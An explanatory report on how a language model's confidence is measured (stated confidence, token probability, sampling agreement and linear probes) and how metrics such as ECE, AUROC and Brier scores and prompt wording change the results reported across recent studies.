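# How the way a language model's confidence is measured changes the result

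## What does it mean to measure a language model's confidence?

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a vast body of text to predict what comes next in a passage. People put factual questions to chat systems that run on these models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Some of the answers are wrong, but they usually read as fluently as the right ones. Researchers use the term "confidence score" for a number that gives the chance that an answer is correct, which users could use to decide which answers to check. There are several ways to obtain a confidence score, and they often give different numbers for the same answer. Rewording the prompt, changing the response scale or using a different scoring procedure can also change the score, even when the answer stays the same.

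### How a model produces an answer

The model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a score called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. If $x_k$ is the logit of token $k$, the token's probability is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{x_i/T}}$$

where $T$, the temperature, is a setting that the user picks. A low temperature piles the probability onto the leading candidates and a high one spreads it out. To write a sentence, the software draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, use the question "Who directed Fight Club?" as an example. The first draw may give "David", and the next draw, with "David"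 now part of the input, may give "Fincher".

A language model passes every token through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a long vector of numbers for each token position, called the hidden state. The prediction of the next token depends only on the last layer's hidden state at the last position, so all the information relevant to that prediction has to reach that vector (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*). Hidden states are therefore an obvious place to look for signs of uncertainty.

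Training on raw text produces a base model, whose probabilities estimate which token would come next in human writing. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and hold a conversation, which is called instruction tuning. This stage often includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate alternative answers and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The model's probabilities then also reflect what the raters liked, which is one reason to be careful about reading them as confidence.

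### Four readings of one answer

Suppose someone asks a model which country won the first men's football World Cup, and the model correctly answers "Uruguay". The readings that follow are invented.

A model's stated confidence is what it writes when asked how sure it is, such as "95 percent" or "very likely". Papers call this verbalized or verbal confidence. It takes the fewest resources to measure. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that one black-box generation is enough, meaning that the researcher runs the model once and needs to see only the output text.

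The token probability is the probability, here 0.58, that the model gave to "Uruguay" as the next token after the question. It always depends on the text before the answer, called the scoring context. A longer answer also needs a rule for combining the probabilities of its tokens. A variant called P(True) shows the model a proposed answer, asks whether it is true or false, and takes the probability of the "True" option. Both measures require access to the model's probabilities, and it can be unclear whether a given model provides them. Nan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, left out token probability for OpenAI's GPT-4o because they treated the model as a black box. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, however, obtained log-probabilities for GPT-4o's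 answer tokens through OpenAI's interface.

To measure sampling agreement, or self-consistency, a researcher might ask a model the same question ten times from scratch. If seven runs give "Uruguay", two "Argentina" and one "Brazil", the score for "Uruguay" is 0.7. This method needs only the model's text output, but it takes ten times as much compute as a single answer, and the researcher has to decide when two differently worded answers count as the same (semantic entropy builds on grouping answers by meaning). The score also depends heavily on the temperature. Keeling and Street observe that a user can make a model look more or less consistent just by changing the sampling settings, and they suggest a temperature of 1 with no truncation of unlikely tokens as the least arbitrary choice.

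A linear probe needs the most access, because the researcher must be able to read the model's internals. The researcher records hidden states while the model answers many questions with known answers, then trains a simple classifier to predict from the hidden state whether the answer is correct. For the "Uruguay" answer, the probe gives 0.62.

The gap between 0.7 and 0.58 could easily be chance. If the ten runs draw from the same distribution that gave "Uruguay" 0.58, there is about a one-in-three chance that seven or more will produce "Uruguay". The real disagreement is between the 95 percent and the other two numbers.

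### Scoring a confidence measure

A confidence measure is calibrated if answers that get 70 percent confidence are right 70 percent of the time, and likewise at every other level. With $c$ for the confidence and $y$ for the outcome (1 if the answer is correct, 0 if not), calibration means $\Pr(y=1 \mid c=p)=p$. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher sorts $N$ answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers $n_m$ in the bin:

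$$\text{ECE}=\sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m-\text{confidence}_m\bigr|$$

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation. Only the order of the scores matters, so a measure that gives every correct answer 0.99 and every wrong one 0.98 has a perfect AUROC but very poor calibration.

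The Brier score responds to both properties. It is the mean of $(c-y)^2$, and lower is better. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, set out its standard decomposition, which goes back to Murphy in 1973. Group the answers by the confidence $c_k$ they received, write $\bar y_k$ for the accuracy in group $k$ and $\bar y$ for the accuracy overall, and the score splits into

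$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{\sum_k \tfrac{n_k}{N}(c_k-\bar y_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}}-\underbrace{\sum_k \tfrac{n_k}{N}(\bar y_k-\bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Reliability is a penalty for miscalibration. Resolution is a reward for sorting the answers into groups that really differ in accuracy. The uncertainty term depends only on how many answers are right, and no confidence measure can change it. Three invented forecasters, each scoring the same 100 answers of which 70 are correct, show how the metrics come apart:

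| Forecaster | ECE | AUROC | Brier | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives every answer 0.70 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Gives 50 answers 0.90 (45 correct) and 50 answers 0.50 (25 correct) | 0 | 0.74 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Uses the same two groups but gives them 0.99 and 0.98 | 0.285 | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.21 |

The forecaster in the top row is perfectly calibrated but useless. All its answers fall in one bin, where confidence equals accuracy, so the ECE is zero. It gives right and wrong answers the same confidence, so the AUROC is 0.5. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated such a forecaster on 100,000 questions with an average accuracy of one half, and got an ECE of 0.00, an AUROC of 0.50 and a Brier score of 0.25.

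Real models come close to this. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) report in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* that GPT-4, when prompted to reason step by step, solved 93.6 percent of a set of school arithmetic problems and stated 100 percent confidence every time. Its ECE of 0.064 looks excellent but is just its error rate.

### The first verdicts

Four early papers set the terms of the subject, and they did not agree on which measure to trust.

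*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) supports using token probabilities to measure confidence, at least for base models and in the right format. When the prompt listed lettered options and the model only had to pick a letter, the probabilities of Anthropic's largest models matched their accuracy well, and calibration improved with size. Replacing one option with "none of the above" harmed calibration. A model trained with RLHF looked badly miscalibrated, but a single temperature adjustment, to 2.5, largely corrected this on three tests. The paper also introduced P(True), the probability a model assigns to a proposed answer being true when asked to judge it.

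Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, objected that a token probability applies to one wording of a claim, so a model that is sure of a claim may still give each of its many paraphrases a low probability. They trained GPT-3 to state its confidence on addition and subtraction problems, then tested it on other arithmetic. On questions with several correct answers, stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.220 (lower is better), against 0.374 for the probability of the answer's tokens. On multiplication and division, stated confidence did worse, scoring 0.155 against 0.104, and giving every answer the same confidence scored 0.153. The results were mixed, although people often remember the paper as a success for stated confidence.

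Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, reported the most encouraging results for stated confidence. In chat models such as ChatGPT and GPT-4, it was usually better calibrated than what they call the model's conditional probabilities, often with half the ECE. But they estimated those probabilities by sampling ten answers and counting how often the most common one appeared, because most providers did not release the actual probabilities. So they were comparing stated confidence with what this report calls sampling agreement. Xiong and colleagues made a similar comparison and favored agreement. They found that stated confidence was far too high, mostly between 80 and 100 percent and in multiples of five. On the arithmetic problems, using agreement among five of GPT-3.5's answers raised the AUROC from 0.548 to 0.927. Methods with access to the model's internals did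 only a little better than those without, and no method was best in every case.

Much of the disagreement between the last two verdicts is about whether calibration or ranking matters more. Xiong and colleagues also tried a prompt from Tian and colleagues that asks for several guesses with a probability for each. Averaged over five datasets on GPT-3.5, its ECE was 0.178, close to the 0.187 for agreement, but its AUROC was 0.652, well below the 0.730 for agreement. Tian and colleagues' GPT-4 results on science exam questions fit the same pattern. Asking for four guesses cut the ECE from 0.219 to 0.056 but left their ranking metric, a relative of AUROC, at about 0.82.

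Newer work has not settled which measure is best. Nan and colleagues found that agreement did best on all three metrics, for two models on three datasets. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six recent open models and confirmed that instruction tuning damages the calibration of token probabilities. On average, tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points and ECE by 13.1 points. Asking the models to state their confidence did not fix this. In all six, after tuning and in chat format, a stated percentage had a higher ECE than P(True), the reverse of what a reader of the 2023 paper might expect.

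The papers calculate ECE differently, so their figures do not belong in one ranking. Kadavath and colleagues used bins with equal numbers of answers and scored only the model's top choice. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used bins of equal width and scored all four options, including the wrong ones, which penalizes a model that states high confidence in any answer it is given. Tian and colleagues squared the gaps between confidence and accuracy.

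### What a measure could be getting wrong

All of these metrics compare a score with the facts, not with the model's own confidence, and it is unclear whether a model has any. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that token probabilities concern the next token and not the strength of a belief, so they do not settle the question. Keeling and Street think it plausible that language models have degrees of belief in something like the human sense, but they call the evidence inconclusive. They add that even if such beliefs exist, the usual measures might fail to track them.

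Herrmann and Levinstein offer a more practical test. They argue that an internal state counts as a belief to the extent that it is accurate, is coherent (a sentence and its negation should not both come out as true), works the same way across subjects, and affects what the model outputs. Meeting all four conditions is hard. When they tested some published probes on sentences with negations in earlier work, accuracy on common facts fell from above 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent.

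To judge measurements, we can use a weaker notion of confidence, as a state that carries information about whether the answer is correct and that affects what the model does. There is decent evidence that language models have such a state. Kumaran and colleagues gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first without and then with an option to abstain. Confidence in the first round predicted which questions each model abstained on in the second. They then altered the hidden state of one model, Gemma 3 27B, by shifting it along the average difference between high-confidence and low-confidence cases. The model abstained less when pushed towards high confidence and more when pushed the other way. They had chosen those cases partly by how little probability the model gave to abstaining, so the selection may explain some of the effect, but the experiment still changed the state rather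 than only measuring a correlation.

With that notion of belief, a measurement can fail in three ways. One is by changing the belief, altering the answer or state it was supposed to record. For example, Xiong and colleagues describe a method that adds a misleading hint to the prompt ("I think the answer might be ...") and checks whether the model keeps its answer, so the measurement itself can change the answer.

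A measurement can misreport a model's belief without changing it. Kumaran and colleagues decoded the hidden state just before the answer and found a richer representation of confidence than either the stated figure or the token probability conveyed.

A confidence score can also reliably track something other than the chance that this answer is correct. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict, from a question alone, whether they would answer it correctly, and acknowledged that a model might instead learn how hard the question is for anyone. To test this, they compared two models of similar ability and found that each predicted its own successes only somewhat better than the other's. ECE and AUROC may not reveal this problem. In a simulation by Xia and colleagues, a score based only on the difficulty of each question got an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83.

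These faults would be easy to tell apart if anyone knew the model's true confidence. Economists who study how people report beliefs can tell participants the correct probability in advance, so they know what a truthful report would be. But nobody can look up the probability a model "really" gives to Uruguay. Economists can also pay people for accurate forecasts, but Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a model cannot collect the money and may not be motivated by it. Good calibration doesn't show that a report is honest either, because a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person, as Lin, Hilton and Evans note.

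These invented readings have several possible explanations. Asking for a percentage may have pushed the model towards certainty. The probe's 0.62 may match the model's state, in which case the 95 percent is inflated. Or the 0.58 may be the misleading number, because some of the probability went to other openings, such as "The winner was Uruguay". Uruguay did win, but that doesn't show which explanation is right, since one correct answer is unsurprising at both 0.58 and 0.95.

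Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed six models a question with an answer and asked for their confidence in the answer. The same answer appeared either in the model's own turn or in the user's. When it appeared in the model's turn, the stated percentage averaged 18 points higher, and confidence expressed in words was 27 points higher. These scores fit three explanations. The placement may change the model's internal state, in which case the confidence reported for each placement could be accurate. The state may stay the same while the model overstates its confidence in its own answers. Or the reported confidence may partly depend on who gave the answer instead of whether it is right.

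## Do the four measures agree with each other?

The four measures agree only weakly, at least in the small open models where researchers have compared them question by question. The clearest disagreements are between stated confidence and the other measures. The apparent size of the disagreement also depends on the calculation. In one dataset, the correlation between stated confidence and a linear probe is 0.09 by one calculation and 0.83 by another.

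### Three measures on the same questions

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compares stated confidence, sampling agreement and a linear probe in five open Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The questions came from six tiers: trivia about popular subjects, trivia about obscure ones, deliberately hard factual questions, school arithmetic problems, easier competition mathematics, and harder competition mathematics. Each of the 30 combinations of model and tier had 500 questions, of which 100 were for the final test.

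With 30 cells, it's easy to find a pattern after the fact, so the researchers set five hypotheses and the rules for passing them in advance. Two hypotheses failed outright, one got partial support and one got none. The researchers could not test the fifth, which compared a base model with its instruction-tuned version, because the base model used essentially only two of the five confidence labels.

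Those labels, which ran from "certain" to "no idea", supplied the stated confidence, and each stood for a fixed probability. Two other response formats gave scores that barely correlated with the label scores. To measure sampling agreement, each model answered every question ten times at a temperature of 0.8. The probe read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Ghosh and colleagues trained the probe to predict whether the ten answers would disagree more than was typical for that cell, not whether the answer was correct.

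Before any adjustment, stated confidence and the probe had a rank correlation of 0.086. A rank correlation compares how two measures order the questions, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. The probe and sampling agreement matched moderately well in most cells, but the probe was trained to match sampling agreement, and on factual questions a simple word-count classifier often did as well as the probe's early layers.

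The probe's training target also makes 0.086 slightly weaker evidence against stated confidence than it seems. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times is consistent but should ideally state low confidence, so the two measures should disagree on some questions. Still, sampling agreement does predict correctness in this dataset, so two good measures would be more closely related than this.

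### Good calibration, poor sorting

All three measures were available for 842 test questions, from ten of the 30 cells. The models got 28 percent of them right.

| Measure | ECE | Reliability (lower is better) | Resolution (higher is better) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Linear probe | 0.050 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.070 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

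Stated confidence has the best ECE but half the resolution of sampling agreement. Ghosh and colleagues describe the stated confidence here as calibrated, which suggests that they first adjusted each cell's scores to fit its accuracy on separate questions. Suppose a model gets a quarter of a cell's questions right and calls nearly every answer "fairly confident". The adjustment turns "fairly confident" into about 0.25, which gives an ECE close to zero but barely separates right answers from wrong ones. The real data look similar, since the adjusted stated confidence never rose above 0.5 in nine of the ten cells. The low ECE therefore comes mostly from the adjustment, not from the model's own words.

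Sampling agreement is less well calibrated than stated confidence but better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Ten samples give a coarse score that is often near one end of the scale, and when nearly all ten agree on a wrong answer, the gap between confidence and accuracy is large. This makes reliability about 0.006 worse than for stated confidence, but the same spread of scores improves resolution by 0.032, about five times as much. Giving all 842 answers a score of 0.28 would give a Brier score of 0.202. Stated confidence improves on this by 0.031 and sampling agreement by 0.056. Someone with time to check only some of the answers would do better to choose them by sampling agreement, but would pick a different measure if they went by ECE.

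The ECE figures are also unstable. Using ten bins instead of 15 lowers the probe's ECE from 0.050 to 0.034. On the larger test sets, where each measure covered a different set of questions, the three ECEs ranged from 0.036 to 0.043, with no reliable difference between the best and worst, so the hypothesis that sampling agreement would be the best calibrated failed.

Larger models show a similar split between calibration and sorting. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had almost the same accuracy (77 and 76 percent) and almost the same ECE for stated confidence (0.067 and 0.069), but their Brier scores differed (0.117 and 0.103). Since accuracy and calibration were so close, the difference probably comes from how well each model's confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones.

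### How 0.09 becomes 0.83

After calibrating each cell separately, Ghosh and colleagues found a pooled correlation of 0.83 between stated confidence and the probe. They say this mostly reflects differences in difficulty between cells. Such differences can raise the correlation in any study that pools tasks.

Suppose a model is right 80 percent of the time in an easy cell and 20 percent of the time in a hard cell of equal size. Calibration moves both measures towards 0.8 in the easy cell and 0.2 in the hard one. Even if the two measures are unrelated within each cell, their rank correlation across the pooled questions is about 0.75, provided the scores from the two cells don't overlap. With four such cells, it is about 0.94.

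The covariance, which is the numerator of a correlation, splits into two parts:

$$\text{Cov}(X,Y)=\underbrace{E[\text{Cov}(X,Y\mid\text{cell})]}_{\text{within cells}}+\underbrace{\text{Cov}(E[X\mid\text{cell}],\,E[Y\mid\text{cell}])}_{\text{between cells}}$$

Only the within-cell part shows whether the measures agree about individual questions. Calibrating each cell adds that cell's accuracy to both measures, which inflates the between-cell part. That accuracy comes from the researchers' answer key, and the model may never have expressed it. Raw stated confidence is not adjusted this way. The resolution figures above may also be inflated, since a calibrated score gains some resolution just by being higher in easy cells than in hard ones.

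Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, tested whether semantic entropy, which measures how widely sampled answers differ in meaning, could be used to decide when a small model should pass a question to a larger one. On synthetic arithmetic it seemed to work well, until they found that a difficulty baseline based only on the number of digits and operations in the question did equally well. On school arithmetic problems, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.871 for spotting the small model's mistakes and easily beat the difficulty baseline.

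### Stated confidence against token probability

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on ten tasks. Eight tasks had a fixed set of options, such as deciding whether a sentence is grammatical or answering a multiple-choice knowledge question. The larger of these tasks were limited to 200 questions each. The models gave an answer and rated their confidence from 0 to 10, and Zhang and colleagues compared this rating with the probability the model gave to its chosen option relative to the other options.

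The correlation across questions averaged 0.135 over all combinations of model, task and prompt. With a correlation of that size, one measure accounts for about 2 percent of the variation in the other.

They also averaged both measures within each combination and correlated the averages, which gave 0.48. Pooling base and instruction-tuned models again produces a correlation, because the tuned models tend to score higher on both measures. The correlation was 0.26 within the base models and −0.005 within the tuned models. Someone looking at a plot of the averages could therefore conclude that the confidence a model expresses in words follows its probabilities, even though it hardly does so for individual answers.

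On the other two tasks, the models wrote free answers, and Zhang and colleagues used semantic entropy over five samples instead of token probability. Averaging their results for ten tuned Llama and Mistral models gives a correlation between stated confidence and low entropy of about 0.40 on TriviaQA (trivia questions), but only 0.08 on CoQA, where the questions form a conversation about a passage. Their base versions averaged 0.19 on TriviaQA and −0.03 on CoQA. So stated confidence can agree fairly well with sampling, at least in tuned models answering questions with short, clear answers.

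### What bunching does to a correlation

Models tend to state confidence near the top of the scale. When Ghosh and colleagues asked for a number from 0 to 100, 87 percent of the replies were 90 or more. This clustering can lower a correlation because models usually give round numbers. Answers that differ in confidence then get the same score, and any error is large compared with the little variation that remains. A narrow range alone would not lower the correlation, because correlation ignores scale. Scores of 9.0, 9.1 and 9.2 put answers in the same order as 2, 5 and 8.

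Here are five invented answers with token probabilities of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9:

| Pattern | Stated confidence (0–10) | Correlation with token probability |
|---|---|---|
| Even use of the scale | 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1.00 |
| Even use, one score a point too high | 5, 7, 7, 8, 9 | 0.96 |
| Bunched near the top | 9, 9, 9, 9, 10 | 0.71 |
| Bunched, one score a point too high | 9, 10, 9, 9, 10 | 0.29 |

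The same one-point error lowers the correlation by 0.04 when the scores are spread out and by 0.42 when they are close together. If all five scores were 9, the correlation would be undefined.

Something like this seems to happen in real models. The standard deviation of stated confidence on the ten-point scale fell from 1.23 points in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model to 0.71 in its Qwen3 counterpart. The average correlation between stated confidence and token probability fell from 0.34 to 0.22 across the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 versions that Zhang and colleagues compared. Token probabilities can also bunch together, often close to 1 in larger tuned models, which leaves little variation for stated confidence to correlate with. This may be why the correlation rises with size in base models but stays flat or falls in tuned ones.

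Zhang and colleagues call stated confidence a "lossy channel", meaning that the model's internal confidence may vary but most of that variation is lost in the number it writes. If that is right, the correlation is low because the model misreports its confidence, and the internal state may be fine. But a correlation of 0.135 could also mean that stated confidence follows something else altogether. In their regressions across 363 combinations of model, task and prompt, more varied scores went with higher correlations, but they didn't vary the spread of scores while holding everything else fixed.

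A confidence measure can be useful even if it correlates poorly with token probability. In a small experiment, OpenAI's gpt-4.1-nano answered each question 16 times, and a vote among those answers decided the final one. The final answer was right 73.1 percent of the time when votes counted equally, 75.3 percent when each vote was weighted by one of three confidence levels, and 78.3 percent when each was weighted by a score from 0 to 10. This suggests that finer scores carry usable information.

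### Association, closeness and calibration

A correlation shows whether two measures rise and fall together, not whether they give similar numbers. If stated confidence is always 0.2 above token probability, the correlation is perfect even though every pair of numbers differs. If token probability alternates between 0.88 and 0.92 while stated confidence stays at 0.90, the two are always within 0.02 of each other but have no association. Two measures can also agree completely without either being calibrated, as when both are 0.9 for every answer but only 60 percent of the answers are right.

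Zhang and colleagues compared base models with tuned ones and found that these tests gave conflicting results. The average correlation between stated confidence and token probability was slightly higher after tuning (0.172 against 0.118), though the difference could be chance. But the distance between the two measures was also larger (0.271 against 0.241), and the ECE of stated confidence was much worse (0.287 against 0.191). Someone who saw only the correlations might conclude that tuning had helped. In the regressions, more varied scores also go with both a higher correlation and a larger distance.

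In the Qwen2.5 study, stated confidence after calibration was on average only 0.006 below sampling agreement, and the differences had a standard deviation of 0.114, but sampling agreement had twice the resolution. When Ghosh and colleagues divided both scores at 0.5, they counted 86 answers with low stated confidence and high agreement, and nine with the reverse. Calibrated stated confidence hardly ever exceeded 0.5, so the cutoff left little room for answers of the second kind, and the counts don't show that the models understate their confidence about ten times as often as they overstate it.

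### What agreement would prove

Even high correlations wouldn't show that either measure was right, because two measures can share an error. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, gave 1,500 hard factual questions to a Qwen reasoning model with 30 billion parameters. Stated confidence and P(True) were both close to certainty whether the answer was right or wrong. Their AUROCs were 0.559 and 0.596, barely better than chance, while agreement among 16 samples had an AUROC of 0.825. A researcher who measured only stated confidence and P(True) could have taken their similarity as evidence that both were accurate.

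Bunching also helped the two weak measures pass tests of logical consistency. If a model is given the answer to the first step of a two-step question, it should be at least as confident about the second step as about the whole question. Sampling agreement broke this rule on 31 percent of questions and stated confidence on only 4.9 percent, but a measure has hardly any room to break the rule when nearly all its scores are close to 1.

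Two measures will also correlate if both follow question difficulty, but this agreement reveals little about the model's own confidence. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (Bao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) examines how closely several measures follow the share of other models that get a question wrong. On two sets of mathematics problems, semantic entropy had an average correlation of about 0.51 with this share, and the average uncertainty of the model's token predictions had one of about 0.25. Among the problems that the model itself got right, the correlations were still 0.44 and 0.14.

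Two measures may also agree because both follow something other than whether the answer is correct. In one task in the 30-model study, the models had to pick out a humorous misspelling of a film or band name. Their accuracy was fairly low, but stated confidence and token probability were unusually well correlated. Zhang and colleagues suspect that both followed how familiar the spelling looked.

A weak correlation is just as hard to interpret, since it does not show which measure is wrong. Checking both against correct answers helps, but the more accurate measure varies from study to study. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites earlier results in which probes reached AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where stated confidence was near chance. Those results and the Qwen results suggest that stated confidence is the weaker measure. However, *An Analysis of Training-Free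 Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) found that stated confidence did better than agreement with three extra samples on 100 TriviaQA questions. In models from two families, stated confidence had AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937, against 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement.

Three extra samples can give only four different scores, which puts agreement at a disadvantage. The models made only nine and eight errors, so a few questions could change these figures a lot. But a larger sample would still have missed some of those errors, since every sample agreed with six of the 17 wrong answers. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compared three measures on 50 graduate-level science questions, using OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini. Sampling agreement had a correlation of 0.31 with correctness, stated confidence 0.21 and P(True) 0.19, but the margins of error were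 so wide that the order means little.

### Larger models and longer tasks

The two main comparisons use models that are small by the standards of late 2026. The largest in the Qwen2.5 study has 7 billion parameters, and the largest in the 30-model study is Mixtral 8x7B, from 2023. Neither study covers all four measures, and most of their questions are answered with a letter, a number or a short phrase. Results could be quite different on long tasks. Lin and colleagues followed four models working as agents for up to 50 steps, and found that stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline based only on the number of steps taken so far.

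Recent studies of frontier models mostly measure stated confidence alone, and they show that it still bunches. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers a confidence of 90 percent or above. In one condition, 123 such answers had an average confidence of 98.5 percent, but 83 percent were right. The scores from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 were more spread out. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) tested eight models on questions that include images. All eight were overconfident on average, by 10 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 5 and by up to 60 for the worst model.

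The gap can be just as large on very hard problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to estimate its chances of settling 100 open conjectures in geometry. Its estimates averaged 62 percent, and it settled 10 percent of the conjectures. The model hadselected only conjectures it gave at least a 50 percent chance of settling, so the result doesn't cover lower estimates.

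There is a little evidence on sampling agreement. Ding drew ten answers from Claude Opus 4.7 on each of 48 science questions. At least eight of the ten agreed on 88 percent of the questions, and 36 percent of those majority answers were wrong. Agreement scores therefore also bunch near the top of their range, which would lower a correlation in the same way.

No one appears to have published a comparison of all four measures on a frontier model. Outside researchers can't train a linear probe on a closed model, but they could run the full comparison on a large open one.

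## Does asking for confidence change the answer or the state behind it?

Asking a model how confident it is can change its answer only if the request comes before the answer. In a test on 30 models, this effect was small and appeared only in base models. Models also seem to compute at least some of their confidence before anyone asks for it.

### What the order of the text allows

Chat systems run on transformers, neural networks in which the hidden state at one token draws on the states at other tokens through a step called attention. In models that write from left to right, attention only reaches backwards. If $x_1,\dots,x_t$ are the tokens so far, the hidden state at position $t$ and layer $\ell$ is

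$$h_t^{(\ell)}=f_\ell(x_1,\dots,x_t)$$

and no later token appears in the formula.

In the World Cup example, suppose the model writes "Uruguay" and the user then asks how likely that answer is to be right. The request doesn't change the probability the model gave "Uruguay", $P(\text{answer}\mid\text{question})$, or the hidden states at that word. It creates new hidden states at its own tokens, and the reported number comes from the last of these. If the number is too high, the request may have led the model to misreport its confidence or to reassess the answer less accurately, but it cannot have made the model surer while it was answering.

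Many prompts put the request first, as in "Answer the question and say how sure you are". The answer's probability is then $P(\text{answer}\mid\text{request},\text{question})$, which may differ from its probability without the request, and every hidden state from the question onwards may differ too. If a prompt asks for the confidence score before the answer, the answer also depends on that score, so a model that has just written "40 percent" might give a different answer from one that has written "95 percent". *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) trains models to give the score first because it then takes only about ten tokens to get one. The training rewards confidence and accuracy together, since training on confidence alone can make the answers worse.

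In a conversation with ten questions, asking for confidence after the first answer can't change that answer, but it can affect the other nine. If a researcher copies an answer into a new prompt and asks about it there, the model recomputes the hidden states for that answer with different text before it.

Token order also helps locate the source of a change in stated confidence. Xia and colleagues had models answer first and asked for their confidence afterwards. Rewording the request for an answer hardly changed the confidence scores (a stability score of 0.986). Rewording the confidence request, for example by changing the scale or replacing "confidence" with "certainty", changed them more (0.913). The models had already answered by then, so the new wording can only have changed the report or the assessment behind it.

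### Taking the request away

To test the effect of asking for confidence before the model answers, Zhang and colleagues compared the average probability of the chosen option with and without the request on the eight tasks with fixed options in their 30-model study. They scaled accuracy so that 0 is guessing and 1 is a perfect score.

| Models and prompt | Accuracy with request | Accuracy without | Probability with request | Probability without |
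|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base models, first prompt | 0.405 | 0.405 | 0.569 | 0.617 |
| Base models, second prompt | 0.413 | 0.405 | 0.596 | 0.617 |
| Instruction-tuned models | 0.367 | 0.370 | 0.875 | 0.881 |

Asking for confidence lowered the probability that base models gave their chosen options by two to five percentage points, and both shifts are statistically significant. The shift for the instruction-tuned models is not significant, and neither are any of the differences in accuracy. The result for the base models counts as a changed belief in a weak sense, because the request altered the probabilities of their answers.

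The five-point shift may have little to do with confidence. Judging by the published examples, removing the confidence request from the first prompt also removed a paragraph of other instructions, such as to pick the closest option if unsure. The second prompt lost only its questions about confidence and the example scores, so its two-point shift is a better estimate of the effect of asking for confidence. The two prompts also differ by almost three points even though both ask for confidence, so the wording of the prompt seems to matter about as much as whether it includes the request.

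Zhang and colleagues compared averages rather than individual answers, so they could have missed changes that cancel out. If a confidence request turned five right answers wrong and five wrong answers right, accuracy would stay the same. Their models also answered with a single option and no reasoning, which gave the request little chance to affect the answer. A model that writes pages of reasoning after reading a confidence request has many more chances to reason differently, and this test did not cover that case.

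### Is there any confidence before the request?

Even if asking a model for its confidence doesn't change its answer, the request might create the confidence that the model reports. The model may have no assessment of "Uruguay" until the user asks for one. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, call this the just-in-time hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the model computes its confidence at the end of the request by going back over the question and the answer. Their alternative is cached retrieval, in which the model computes its confidence while it answers, stores it in the hidden states and retrieves it when someone asks.

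Kumaran and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Gemma 3 27B, a 62-layer model, using trivia questions. The prompt shows a question with an answer that the model gave in an earlier run, then asks for one of ten confidence labels, from "no chance" to "almost certain", with no reasoning. The line break straight after the answer is useful to examine because its hidden state cannot depend on the request that follows. The colon at the end of the prompt is also important because the model produces its label there. For comparison, they ran the same tests on the token just after the line break.

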